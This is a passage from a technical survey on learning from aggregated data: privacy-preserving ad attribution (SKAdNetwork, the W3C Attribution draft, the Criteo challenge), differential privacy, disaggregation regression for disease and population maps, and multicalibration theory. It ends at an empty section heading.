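Apple's SKAdNetwork measures ads for apps by sending separate messages instead of totals. After someone installs an app, the phone waits for a partly random time and then sends the ad network a signed message with a campaign number and a coarse code for what the person did in the app, but no user identifier. The network can count messages per campaign but can't match them to impressions, so the campaign is the bag. If few people install the app from a campaign, Apple shortens the campaign number and coarsens or withholds the code. AdAttributionKit, its 2024 successor, keeps this design and also covers app stores other than Apple's. Both rely on delays and coarse codes rather than noise in the counts.

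Google's Attribution Reporting, for Chrome and Android, had two kinds of report. Event-level reports linked a few bits of information about a conversion to a single click or view, and the browser sometimes replaced the true data with random data. Summary reports worked much like the W3C draft. Each impression could contribute at most 65,536 units across all the groups the ad company defined. An *aggregation service*, running on protected cloud servers, added up the contributions and added noise proportional to that limit.

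In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire Attribution Reporting on both platforms (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). It would also retire Protected Audience, which ran ad auctions inside the browser, and Private Aggregation, another system for reporting totals. Google cited low adoption and industry feedback about the expected value of these technologies. It had already decided that Chrome would keep third-party cookies, the main tool for tracking people across sites, which probably gave advertisers little reason to switch. Google continues to work on the W3C draft.

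### Objections to the W3C draft

The W3C working group agreed in May 2026 that the draft was ready for review by other W3C groups. The latest version, dated September 10, is still a working draft, which W3C does not endorse. In July, Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C's Attribution API* reported that people familiar with the process expected a formal recommendation by the end of 2026.

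W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web standards, sent its comments in August, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, one of the editors, replied in September (W3C, *WG New Spec*, 2026). The reviewers noted that each site's privacy guarantee depends on two assumptions that, according to the draft itself, cannot hold in practice. One is that results given to one site do not affect the data of another. For example, a shop that learns which ads work may win customers from a competitor, which changes the competitor's data. Thomson called the gap narrow because sites learn only general facts this way. Closing it would delay results by a week, which he said would make the system useless for many purposes. The reviewers also objected that each browser chooses its own privacy settings. Thomson answered that this was deliberate, because browser makers wanted to compete on them.

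Other critics worry about fraud and market power. A dishonest site can show ads to people who are about to buy anyway and collect the credit. Don Marti, a former participant in the W3C discussions, told Digiday that the proposal "rewards attribution fraud" and favors search, social media and app stores over news publishers. Thomson conceded that the system can make this fraud worse, especially if all the credit goes to the last ad, but said shops can withhold suspicious reports from the totals. James Rosewell of the Movement for an Open Web argued in Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* that the design gives browser makers too much influence over measurement. Scott Messer, an industry consultant, replied that it "might be a stretch" to think the proposal mainly benefits the largest platforms.

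Angelina Eng, formerly of the advertising trade body IAB, raised the objection that matters most for training a classifier. She told Digiday that most marketers would prefer records of single events, because they could then regroup the data and build their own models. The W3C design fixes the grouping when the browser stores the impression.

The draft also includes the caveat that some people who see an ad would have bought the product anyway. Even a model that predicts conversions perfectly therefore does not show how many purchases an ad caused. To measure that, an advertiser has to withhold the ad from a randomly chosen group.

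### The Criteo challenge

In 2021, the advertising company Criteo ran a public competition to test how well a model can learn from such totals. The competition simulated Chrome's early proposals. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (2022) explains that under one of these proposals, advertisers could still use many features to compute a bid but could not collect individual records for training. Google later developed this proposal into Protected Audience, which it has now retired.

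*Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge's data and results. Criteo started with 88 million ad impressions, each with 19 features. About 10% of the impressions led to a click and 0.5% to a sale. Criteo published one table for each feature and one for each pair of features, 190 in all. Each row gave the number of impressions, clicks and sales for one value or pair of values, with noise of standard deviation 17 added to every count. Participants also got a labeled sample about a thousandth the size of the main data and about a million individual unlabeled test impressions.

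Two methods did well. Most teams used *enriching*, which looks up in the tables the click rates for each impression's feature values and pairs of values, and adds these rates as features to the small labeled sample. The teams then trained an ordinary classifier, such as boosted decision trees, on that sample.

The winning team used *aggregated logistic regression*, which needs no individual labels. The model has one weight for each table row. As with the mean operator, the labels affect training only through sums, here the click counts in the tables. To update a weight, the method compares the row's click count with the number the model predicts. Suppose a row has 20,000 impressions and 3,000 clicks, and the unlabeled sample contains 200 similar impressions with an average predicted probability of 12%. The model predicts 2,400 clicks for the row, which is 600 too few, so the row's weight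 should rise.

The table shows how much each model reduced the cross-entropy loss, compared with always predicting the average rate. A perfect model would score 1.

| Training data | Clicks | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| All individual labels | 0.312 | 0.338 |
| Tables and individual impressions (winning team) | 0.295 | 0.322 |
| Tables only | 0.265 | 0.284 |

The winner's loss was about 2.5% higher than with individual labels on both tasks. This small difference is equivalent to losing a lot of data. Even with about 3.5 million individual impressions, more than the competition provided, aggregated logistic regression only performed about as well as a model trained on 10% of the individual labels. The winner also trained on the features of the test impressions, which a real advertiser could not do. However, Diemert and colleagues found that this helped only modestly if the regularization was well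 tuned.

The third row is closest to a system that releases only totals. Its method fits a statistical model to the tables, generates artificial impressions from that model and uses them in place of real ones. In these experiments, aggregation mattered far more than noise. Removing the noise improved aggregated logistic regression by less than 0.001 on the table's scale. Diemert and colleagues concluded that the industry needs either a different design or a breakthrough in learning from aggregates alone.

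### Why the random-bag theory does not apply

Advertising tables break most of the assumptions behind the sample-size bounds for random bags.

Each row is a bag of impressions that share feature values, which biases the stand-in label kα − (k − 1)p. Suppose the overall click rate p is 10% and a row has k = 225 impressions and 111 clicks. The stand-in label is then 111 − 22.4 = 88.6 for every impression in the row, although the row's average click probability is about 0.49.

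The bags overlap because each impression appears in 190 tables. Overlap helps aggregated logistic regression, because each row provides information about a different weight, but it also means that more noise is needed for the same privacy guarantee. One impression can change three counts in each table, and the standard deviation of the required noise grows with the square root of the number of tables. If Criteo had published only one table, a standard deviation of 1.2 would have given the same guarantee as 17 did for all 190.

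**The proportions are noisy.** Noise of 17 in the click count shifts the click rate by about 17 percentage points in a row with 100 impressions, but by only 0.17 points in a row with 10,000. The noise can also make rates negative. Criteo left out rows with fewer than ten impressions, so rare combinations have no proportions.

**The learner may not see the members of a bag.** In the Criteo challenge, the learner could see individual features only for the small samples, and the results show how much these samples helped.

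Two problems in the W3C design are harder to fix with more data. The first is that some conversions are missing, because the browser cannot connect an ad on a phone with a purchase on a laptop, and it reports zeros when the budget runs out. If a browser's weekly budget were 1, two purchases that each used 0.43 would fit, but a third that followed ads from the same week would not be counted. Frequent buyers would therefore look less likely to respond to ads than they are. Random noise averages out over many bags, but this error does not, because it always lowers the count and depends on the kind of person.

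The second problem is that one purchase may follow several ads. If all the credit goes to the last ad, an impression's label depends on whether the person saw another ad before buying. Moment matching and similar methods require labels to be independent given the features, but the labels of impressions shown to the same person are then not independent.

### Aggregation and differential privacy

A large group does not by itself protect its members. In a pure bag, where everyone has the same label, the total reveals every label. Two totals can also reveal one person's label if their groups differ only by that person. For example, if 123 of 1,000 people made a purchase, and the count without Anna is 122, then Anna made a purchase.

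*Differential privacy* rules out such inferences. It extends label differential privacy, which PriorBoost used, to all of a person's data. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

P(R with the person's data) ≤ e^ε · P(R without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Exact totals fail this test for every ε, because an attacker who knows all the other labels can subtract them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues likewise note that publishing label proportions hides labels to some extent but is not differentially private.

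Reviewers of the W3C draft worried that a shop could assemble a batch of only 20 reports to learn about one person. Thomson replied that the guarantee doesn't depend on the batch size, which could be 1, because a shop might already know what all the other reports contain. The protection comes from the noise. With a noise scale of 14, a purchase of value 3 can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(3/14) = 1.24. If the shop thought there was a 10% chance that a buyer had seen the ad, the totals could raise this to at most 12%.

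The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. Criteo's noise corresponded to ε = 10, for which the factor is about 22,000. In the worst case, this can turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty. Criteo's tables did not fully meet even this standard, because Criteo removed small rows before adding noise. If nine other impressions share a pair of values, the row for that pair appears only if a tenth impression has the same pair, so the row's presence reveals the tenth impression. Diemert and colleagues found that randomly assigning the pairs to a fixed number of rows solves this problem with almost no loss of accuracy, with a score of 0.291 instead of 0.292.

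Average risk can be much lower than worst-case risk. Suppose half of all labels are positive and an attacker with no useful features guesses the majority label of each random bag. The attacker guesses 75% of labels correctly in bags of two, 62% in bags of ten and 54% in bags of 100. But on average, one in 512 bags of ten has labels that are all the same, which reveals all ten. When positive labels are rare, the greater risk comes from bags that contain them. If 0.5% of people buy, one purchase in a bag of ten raises each member's probability of having bought from 0.5% to 10%.

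Robert Busa-Fekete, Adam Smith and four co-authors studied such attacks in 2024. They measured how much better an attacker can guess a person's label after seeing the released data than from the features alone. Across their tests, differentially private methods traded off privacy and accuracy at least as well as plain aggregation did.

Differential privacy does not prevent accurate predictions about individuals. A model trained on millions of noisy reports can learn that people who read camera reviews often buy cameras. It can then predict that Anna, who reads camera reviews, will buy one, even if her browser never sent a report.

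## From area totals to fine-grained maps

Health ministries often know how many malaria cases each district had, but not where in the district the patients live. A program that hands out bed nets needs the rate for each *pixel*, a square of land typically 1 or 5 kilometers wide. Satellites and surveys supply features for every pixel, such as temperature, elevation and travel time to the nearest city. Geographers call these features covariates. *Disaggregation regression* estimates the pixel rates from the district totals and the covariates. In the terms of the earlier sections, a district is a bag and a pixel is an instance, but the hidden label is a count instead of a class, so the method is the count counterpart of proportion matching.

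### The model

The usual model for the total of district i is

y_i ~ Poisson(Σ_j w_ij exp(f(x_ij))).

- y_i is the number of cases in the district.
- w_ij is the population of pixel j in that district, in thousands.
- x_ij holds the pixel's covariates.
- f is the function to learn. It gives the logarithm of the pixel's rate, so exp(f) is the number of cases per thousand people and can't be negative.
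- The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when cases occur independently and their expected number is known.

The cases in each pixel follow a Poisson distribution, and a sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. We can therefore calculate the probability of a district's total without knowing any pixel's count.

Suppose a district has two pixels with 1,000 people each, and the current f is 0 for one and 2 for the other. The expected counts are 1 and 7.39, or 8.39 in total. If the district reports 12 cases, the model attributes them to the pixels in proportion to the expected counts, giving 1.43 and 10.57. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each pixel's f is the attributed count minus the expected count, here 0.43 and 3.18. Training therefore raises both rates, but mostly the one already high.

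A simpler method would average the covariates over each district and run an ordinary regression on the averages. This is harmless if the rate is a linear function of the covariates, but not if it is exponential. The two pixels have a mean rate of (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19, while the rate at the mean of f is exp(1) = 2.72. A regression on averages can't distinguish this mixed district from one where f is 1 everywhere, although the mixed district's rate is 54% higher. This also causes ecological bias in the estimated effects. Compared with a district where f is 0 everywhere, the mixed district's average f is higher by 1 but the log of its rate is higher by 1.43, so a regression on these two districts would exaggerate the effect by 43%.

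*Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes* (Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues, 2018) tested the shortcut on artificial data with known individual rates and bags of about 150 points. Regression on averaged features scored above 2.4 on a measure where lower is better, which was worse than the 2.22 from giving every point its bag's average rate.

### What the spatial term adds

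Covariates never explain all the variation in a disease. Nandi, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *disaggregation*, a software package for the statistical language R, therefore model the log rate of a pixel at location s as

β₀ + β·x + GP(s) + u_i.

The first two terms are an ordinary linear model. GP(s) is a *Gaussian process*, a random surface on which nearby places have similar values. One parameter sets the size of its variations, and another, the range, sets the distance beyond which the correlation between two places falls below 0.1. The last term shifts all pixels in district i by the same amount, so it helps fit the total but doesn't change the pattern inside the district.

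Many surfaces fit the same totals, and the Gaussian process makes some of them more probable than others. The package's prior favors a flat surface, so a bump or slope appears only if it improves the fit enough. If a district's northern neighbor has a high rate and its southern neighbor a low one, the surface usually slopes down from north to south across the district, giving its northern pixels higher rates. This slope comes from the neighbors' totals and the assumption of smoothness, since the district's own total would fit the opposite slope just as well.

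*Areal Disaggregation* (Wu, Lindgren and Hanson, 2026) uses the demographic makeup of each small area, along with covariates and information from neighboring areas. If the data give birth rates by age group, an area with a larger share of young women will have a higher expected birth rate, even if the rate for each age group is the same everywhere.

The package finds the most probable parameters and approximates the uncertainty around them with a normal distribution, because a sampling method would take too long. It represents the surface approximately, by its values at the corners of a mesh of triangles. A finer mesh is more accurate but slower to compute. *Predicting Malaria Incidence Using Artifical Neural Networks and Disaggregation Regression* (2023) still describes the package as slow and as limited in modeling non-linear relationships.

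Law and colleagues put the Gaussian process on f itself, so the effects of the covariates can also take any smooth form. Their malaria data had 1,044,683 pixels, and the exact calculation would need the covariance of every pair, about a trillion numbers, so they described the surface by its values at one landmark per training district and maximized a lower bound on the probability of the totals. This bound contains the expected logarithm of a sum, which has no exact formula. They tried two approximations, one that kept exp(f) and one that replaced it with f². The two predicted about equally well on the artificial data, but the uncertainty estimates were reliable only with f².

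Flexible models also need more information than totals usually contain. In *Improving disaggregation models of malaria incidence by ensembling non-linear models of prevalence*, Lucas, Nandi and colleagues (2022) consider incidence totals from large, varied areas too weak to estimate complex non-linear models. They added surveys that measure infection at single points, which relate directly to local conditions but are rare in many countries.

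### Why held-out districts do not test the pixels

Researchers usually have no pixel counts, so they withhold some districts, predict their totals and compare the predictions with the actual totals. This check can miss the kind of swap that the fixed pair of instances allowed. If half the people in every district lived near a river and half on dry land, a map that exchanged the two groups' rates would predict every withheld total just as well. Real districts differ in their mix, so their totals contain some information about the pixels, but perhaps not much.

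Law and colleagues had this problem with their malaria data, which came from 957 districts containing 13 to 6,667 pixels each. Their Gaussian-process method predicted withheld districts significantly better than a neural network did. They cautioned that a model could score well on districts by using only the spatial coordinates, because malaria varies smoothly from one district to the next. They also checked the map and found higher predicted rates along rivers, a known risk factor. This makes the map more plausible but doesn't measure its accuracy.

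Arambepola, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *A simulation study of disaggregation regression for spatial disease mapping*, tested how well accuracy at the district level indicates accuracy at the pixel level. They simulated malaria cases for every pixel of India and Madagascar from real covariate maps, added them up by administrative area and used the R package to fit a model to the totals. For each run, they calculated the correlation between predicted and true rates across withheld areas and across pixels. Over all the runs, these two measures had a correlation of only 0.52 with each other. Roughly a tenth of the runs had a pixel correlation below 0.6, and more than half of those had an area correlation above 0.75.

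In the same simulations, the model always got six covariates. When only these six affected the true risk, its pixel predictions were accurate even for large areas. When six or nine further covariates also affected the risk but were hidden from the model, accuracy depended on the size of the areas. With the largest units (averaging 98,000 km² in India and 27,000 km² in Madagascar), the model did worse in 18% to 45% of runs than a flat map, which gives each pixel its area's observed rate. With nine hidden covariates, 38% of these units in India and 27% in Madagascar had a correlation below 0.3 between predicted and true pixel rates. With Madagascar's smallest units, averaging 400 km², the correlations were consistently high.

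Arambepola and colleagues think India's second-level units may be too large, at 4,800 km² on average, but they got good results with Madagascar's, at 5,200 km², so size isn't the only factor. They expect real data to be harder than their simulated data, which left out unreported cases, travel and non-linear effects.

### Checks with finer data

A direct check needs finer data that the model did not use. In *Fine-scale malaria risk mapping from routine aggregated case data*, Sturrock, Cohen and colleagues (2014) tested a 1 km map of malaria risk in Swaziland, now Eswatini, which had traced patients to their homes. They fitted the map to the number of cases at each health facility, 221 in all. They then compared the predicted risk at patients' homes with the risk at 10,000 random points, chosen in proportion to population and to the chance of seeking treatment at a public facility. A patient's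 home had a higher predicted risk than a random point 84% of the time.

Part of this success comes from differences between the areas that the facilities serve, which the facility counts already show. The map also showed lower risk in places far from a facility. Sturrock and colleagues adjusted for people who don't seek treatment. But if distant cases went unrecorded more often than they assumed, the test would miss the error because it used only recorded patients.

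Researchers can also test disaggregation by hiding the detail in fine-grained data. Wu and colleagues used Kenya's 2022 health survey, which records locations precisely enough to estimate birth rates for 290 constituencies. They gave their models data only at the level of the 47 counties, then compared the models' constituency estimates with those from the full data. The correlation was above 0.9 nationally but averaged only 0.52 to 0.55 within counties, which is the better measure of what disaggregation adds. The full-data estimates are uncertain too, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in them rather than in the models.

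In their simulations, the models recovered differences between constituencies almost perfectly when these came from observed covariates, or from hidden ones that varied smoothly across the map. Accuracy fell sharply when each constituency also had its own independent deviation. County data contain no information about which constituency has which deviation, and surveying more people in the same counties does not help.

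### Population maps from satellite images

Population maps are easier to check than disease maps, because some censuses publish counts for very small areas. Widely used population grids, such as WorldPop and LandScan, spread census totals over the land using weights based on data such as night lights, roads and buildings. Researchers choose the weights by hand or fit them to the totals.

Jobanputra, Vollmer and Großmann (2026), in *Puffin*, replace these clues with AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes satellite data for each place as 64 numbers. A small neural network turns the 64 numbers into a mean μ and a variance σ² for the count in each small unit. The network treats the counts as independent and normally distributed, so the total has mean Σμ and variance Σσ², and training makes the observed totals as probable as possible. To produce the map, the method divides the gap between the observed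 and predicted totals according to variance:

estimate = μ + (σ²/Σσ²)·(observed total − Σμ).

If two cells have means of 20 and 60 and variances of 4 and 16, and the region has 90 residents, the means fall 10 short of the total. This gap is split in proportion to the variances, adding 2 to the first cell and 8 to the second, so the estimates are 22 and 68. Negative estimates are set to zero, and the rest are reduced to match the total.

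Jobanputra and colleagues score the maps with a *within-region R²*, which is 1 minus the squared error of the estimates divided by the squared error of an even split. A perfect map scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a map worse than an even split scores below 0. For true counts of 0, 0, 10 and 30 and estimates of 2, 4, 12 and 22, the score is 1 − 88/600 = 0.85. A method can get a high ordinary R² from information already in the totals. In one test around Berlin, the even split had an ordinary R² of 0.83.

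The table compares the method with smooth interpolation between neighboring totals and with Goodman's regression on the same satellite features. The German figures are averages over 18 combinations of region and cell size.

| Quantity | Interpolation | Goodman's regression | Puffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, Berlin area | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Population, Germany | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Population, US census blocks | −0.41 | −1.04 | 0.38 |
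| Jobs, US census blocks | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Votes cast, US precincts | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Gun violence, US census blocks | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

In Germany, the linear regression does almost as well as the network, so most of the gain comes from the satellite features. On US blocks, which vary enormously in area, the other methods probably fail because they assign many residents to large empty blocks. The network's own predictions also fail there, scoring −0.56 before the method divides up the gap. Jobanputra and colleagues did not test the same network with a simpler way of splitting the total or compare their maps with a published population grid, so it is unclear how much the variances contribute.

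The Berlin test also shows that the fit to area totals can be a poor guide to when to stop training. With only 73 training regions of 10 by 10 km, the error on individual cells began to rise after about 100 passes through the data. The fit to the totals of withheld regions kept improving until pass 485, so stopping there would have produced a worse map than stopping near pass 100.

Most population grids give one number per cell, although a 2025 version of LandScan by Daniel Adams and colleagues also reports uncertainty. Puffin's 90% intervals contained the true count 87% to 93% of the time, but Jobanputra and colleagues set the width of those intervals using true fine-scale counts from other regions, and the resulting width factor did not work in new settings. The method can therefore produce estimates for a country without any fine-grained census data, but not reliable intervals.

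### The modifiable areal unit problem

The results also depend on where the district boundaries run. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. For example, suppose there are four villages of 1,000 people each.

| Village | Temperature | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 20 °C | 2 |
| Northeast | 23 °C | 1 |
| Southwest | 21 °C | 6 |
| Southeast | 24 °C | 4 |

If the boundary separates north from south, the northern district has 3 cases and the southern has 10, and each southern village is one degree warmer than the northern village on the same side. A model with exp(β₀ + β·temperature) fits both totals exactly if each degree multiplies the rate by 10/3, or about 3.3. If the boundary separates west from east, the western district has 8 cases and the eastern has 5, and the eastern villages are three degrees warmer. The same model fits these totals exactly if each degree multiplies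 the rate by about 0.85. So heat appears to increase malaria under one boundary and reduce it under the other, even though the model is defined at the village level and uses the right populations. This happens because the model omits a covariate other than temperature that raises the rate in the south.

*The effect of the modifiable areal unit problem on ecological model inference* (2025) reports simulations in which the true effect of a covariate was 1 and Australian zones were redrawn 100 times at each of several levels of aggregation. Small zones gave nearly the same estimate every time, but it was too low. As the zones grew, the estimates depended more on where the boundaries fell. Agreement between several sets of small zones therefore doesn't show that the estimate is right. In *Analyzing spatial aggregation error in statistical models of late-stage cancer risk*, Luo, McLafferty and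 Wang (2010) compared zip codes with census blocks in two Illinois counties and found that the effect of aggregation on the coefficients also depended heavily on the study area.

The boundaries of the small units matter too. Officials draw US voting precincts according to where voters live, so within a typical county the largest precinct has about 110 times the area of the smallest but only 9 times the votes. Accounting for area improved Jobanputra and colleagues' population maps of census blocks but made their vote maps much worse, so they left it out for precincts. Even then, splitting each county's votes evenly among its precincts beat every method they tried.

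## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

The methods so far start from group totals and try to recover a probability for each individual. An analyst may instead already have a predictor, such as a hospital's risk score, and want to check which group totals it gets right. The theory of such checks assumes richer data than LLP does, since the analyst sees every individual's outcome and adds up outcomes only to run the tests.

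The fixed pair {a, b}, with posteriors 0.9 and 0.2, illustrates the difference. A predictor that swaps the two values fits any amount of bag data. An analyst with individual outcomes can put all the copies of a in one group, find that 90% of them are positive, and reject the swapped predictor, which gives them 20%. Usually, though, each person's record occurs only once, and a single outcome can't confirm or refute a probability of 20%. The analyst can then test only averages over groups, so the result depends on which groups the analyst checks.

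### Calibration within groups

A predictor h is *calibrated* if, for every value v it outputs, a share v of the instances with h(x) = v are positive. A model can meet this weak requirement by outputting the base rate p for everybody. A calibrated predictor can also be miscalibrated within every group, as in this example with two groups of 200 people.

| Prediction | Positive in group A | Positive in group B | Positive overall |
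|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |
| Average: 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The last column matches the predictions exactly, and the average prediction is right in both groups. But the true risks in group A are further apart than the predictions, and those in group B are closer together. A doctor who treats everybody with a predicted risk above 25% would skip 100 people in group B whose true risk is 30%.

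Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defined *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to rule this out. A predictor is multicalibrated on a collection C of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated within every group in C. *Multi-accuracy* is a weaker condition, which requires only that the average prediction equal the average outcome in every group. The predictor in the table satisfies it for A and B.

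Their motivation was fairness. A bank that gives every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate is calibrated for that community, but it treats its most creditworthy members as average. If C contains every large group that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four attributes, the bank has to get the average right for those members too. The definition lets predictions be off by a tolerance τ and lets the predictor fail on a share τ of each group, because some combinations of group and prediction are too rare to check.

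### Correcting one cell at a time

Call the members of one group who get roughly the same prediction a *cell*. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for everybody.
2. Look for a large enough cell in which the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than τ.
3. Add the difference to every prediction in that cell, and cut off results below 0 or above 1.
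4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such cell remains.

For the predictor in the table, the first correction could lower the prediction of 0.2 in group A to 0.1. Three more corrections would set the predictions to 0.7 for the rest of group A and to 0.3 and 0.5 in group B. If the groups overlap, correcting the predictions in one can introduce errors in another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

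The proof that it does end uses the squared error. If Δ is the gap in a cell, adding Δ changes the squared error of one member by

(h + Δ − y)² − (h − y)² = Δ² − 2Δ(y − h).

The average of y − h over the cell is Δ, so the average change is Δ² − 2Δ² = −Δ². If the cell holds a share γ of the population, the overall squared error falls by γΔ². The four corrections in the example each lower it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. Since the squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, there can be at most

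1/(γτ²)

corrections of size τ or more in cells of mass γ or more. For τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, that is 40,000. Starting from 1/2 puts the initial error at 1/4, which reduces the limit to 10,000.

Here γ is the mass of a cell, which can be far smaller than a group. Suppose the smallest group is 1% of the population, predictions fall into 20 levels of width 0.05, and the algorithm skips cells with less than 0.25% of their group. The smallest cell it corrects then has a mass of 0.000025, which raises the limit from 10,000 to 4 million. The known lower bounds on iteration counts are narrower in scope. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) proves that its own algorithm sometimes needs about 1/ε³ rounds to reach a calibration error of ε, even with no groups to check, but the proof does not cover other algorithms.

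The finished predictor is a starting value plus a list of corrections, so its size depends on the number of corrections and the complexity of the rules that define the groups, not on how many groups C contains or how complicated the true η is. Multicalibration also reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that they can turn any existing model into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is less than 6τ higher, and that any large change this makes to the model's predictions makes them more accurate.

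Step 2 takes the most computation. If C has no useful structure, the algorithm has to check every group. Finding a miscalibrated group is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, in which the learner must do slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in C predicts the labels reasonably well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some collections must grow as a power of the number of groups.

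### How many outcomes it takes

The cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier measurements of the same data. Thousands of corrections based on one sample could therefore fit its noise, while drawing a new sample for each correction would use far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy to add noise to the measurements. This limits the influence of any single outcome, so the sample can be reused. For groups of mass at least γ, their method needs on the order of log|C|/(τ^5.5·γ^1.5) labeled instances.

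Later work usually measures the average gap, weighting each prediction by how often it occurs, which lowers the number of instances needed. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, put the number needed for an average error of ε at about 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 8,000 for ε = 0.05. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a general lower bound that needs only about log⁴(1/ε) groups.

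Until recently, every method that reached this rate produced a randomized predictor, which could give two identical people different predictions. Randomness can also make a predictor calibrated when it otherwise would not be. Suppose half of all instances are of a type that is always negative and the other half are of a type that is always positive. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if it outputs 1/3 for negatives with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise, and outputs 2/3 for positives with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. If it gave all instances of a type the same one of these values, its calibration error would be at least 1/6. The best earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶ instances, or 64 million for ε = 0.05. Noarov and Roth reached 1/ε³ with a deterministic predictor by restricting its values for common types of instance to a narrow range around the observed average.

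Multicalibration is also strictly harder than calibration when predictions come one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), the total multicalibration error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with only three non-overlapping groups, if group membership may depend on the prediction. Some methods for calibration alone have error that grows more slowly.

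In principle, random bags could replace the individual outcomes. The stand-in label kα − (k − 1)p has the right average in any cell because a cell depends only on features. But for bags of 100 with p = 1/2, its noise would raise the number of instances needed by a factor of about 100.

### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the same problem through a game. Draw a random person and attach either the person's real outcome or a simulated one, which is positive with probability h(x). A *tester*, which is a program that sees the person's record and the outcome, then answers 0 or 1. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a collection of testers if every tester in it satisfies

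|P(answer 1 | real outcome) − P(answer 1 | simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

If a tester answers 1 for positive members of some group, its probability of answering 1 differs between real and simulated outcomes by the group's mass times the gap between the average outcome and the average prediction. This difference is zero for groups A and B in the table. A tester that also sees the prediction can answer 1 only for positive members of group A with a prediction of 0.2. It then answers 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 on real outcomes and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on simulated ones, so it detects the error.

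Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. They prove that the first is equivalent to multi-accuracy and the second to multicalibration. Equivalent here means that each condition guarantees the other for a closely related collection of groups or testers. In the table, s is the size of the testers, q the number of queries they may make, d the length of a person's record in bits, and c a constant.

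| Level | What the tester sees besides the record and the outcome | Equivalent condition | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multi-accuracy | About s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for this person | Multicalibration | About s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for anyone it asks about | – | s·q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | The predictor's program | – | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

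The size never depends on how complicated the real process is, but at the strongest level the upper bound on it is still enormous. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the exponent of d is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The size actually needed may be smaller.

Dwork and colleagues also show that a large amount of computation is unavoidable at the third level, assuming that a well-known counting problem on networks is as hard as researchers believe. In their construction, some people's outcomes are the answers to hard computations. A fast tester could not do these computations alone, but it can check the answers by querying the predictor on slightly easier ones. To pass, the predictor has to solve problems that are far too hard for the testers to solve themselves.

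They take this as an argument that auditors of risk scores, such as those courts use, should be able to query the algorithm and not just read its past predictions. The benefit comes from questions that depend on the case at hand, such as how the score would change for a similar defendant. If an auditor asks all the questions beforehand and keeps only a short summary of the answers, a larger collection of sample-access testers can do the same job.

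A predictor can pass all these tests and still be wrong about every individual. Suppose that every outcome is fixed in advance, that half of them are positive, and that no efficient program can tell people with positive outcomes from the rest. A predictor that outputs 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, though each person's true probability is 0 or 1.

### One predictor for many decisions

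A multicalibrated predictor can be used for decisions that nobody had in mind during training. If missing a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 1/5. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 1/2. Changing the cutoff is enough for any ratio of harms if the doctor has the true posterior η, but it may not be with an ordinary model, because the best linear classifier can weigh the features quite differently when that ratio changes.

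In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) call a predictor an *omnipredictor* for a family of losses and a class C of competing rules if, for every loss in the family, a simple transformation of its predictions does almost as well as the best rule in C for that loss. The transformation may depend on the loss but requires no further data. They prove that a predictor multicalibrated on C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet mild smoothness conditions.

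*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives a short argument, which again uses simulated outcomes. Here it is for a competing rule r that answers yes or no:

1. Acting on h costs the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones, because the action depends only on h, and h is calibrated.
2. On simulated outcomes, acting on h is the best possible policy, because h is their true probability.
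3. The rule r costs the same on simulated outcomes as on real ones, because h has the right average among the people r selects and among the rest.

Acting on h therefore leads to no more loss than following r, however the two mistakes are weighted. The predictor in the table satisfies these conditions for groups A and B, so it is at least as good as any rule that decides by group alone. Rules that also use other information can do better.

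The guarantee is relative to C. Gopalan and colleagues extended it to weighted sums of a few functions in C, but found that it can fail for nonconvex losses and for rules that apply a cutoff to a function in C. Omniprediction takes less data than multicalibration, and according to Noarov and Roth, about 1/ε² instances are enough for it. For ε = 0.05, that is 400 instances, ignoring constants and a factor that depends on the size of the class.

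### Reconciling two predictors

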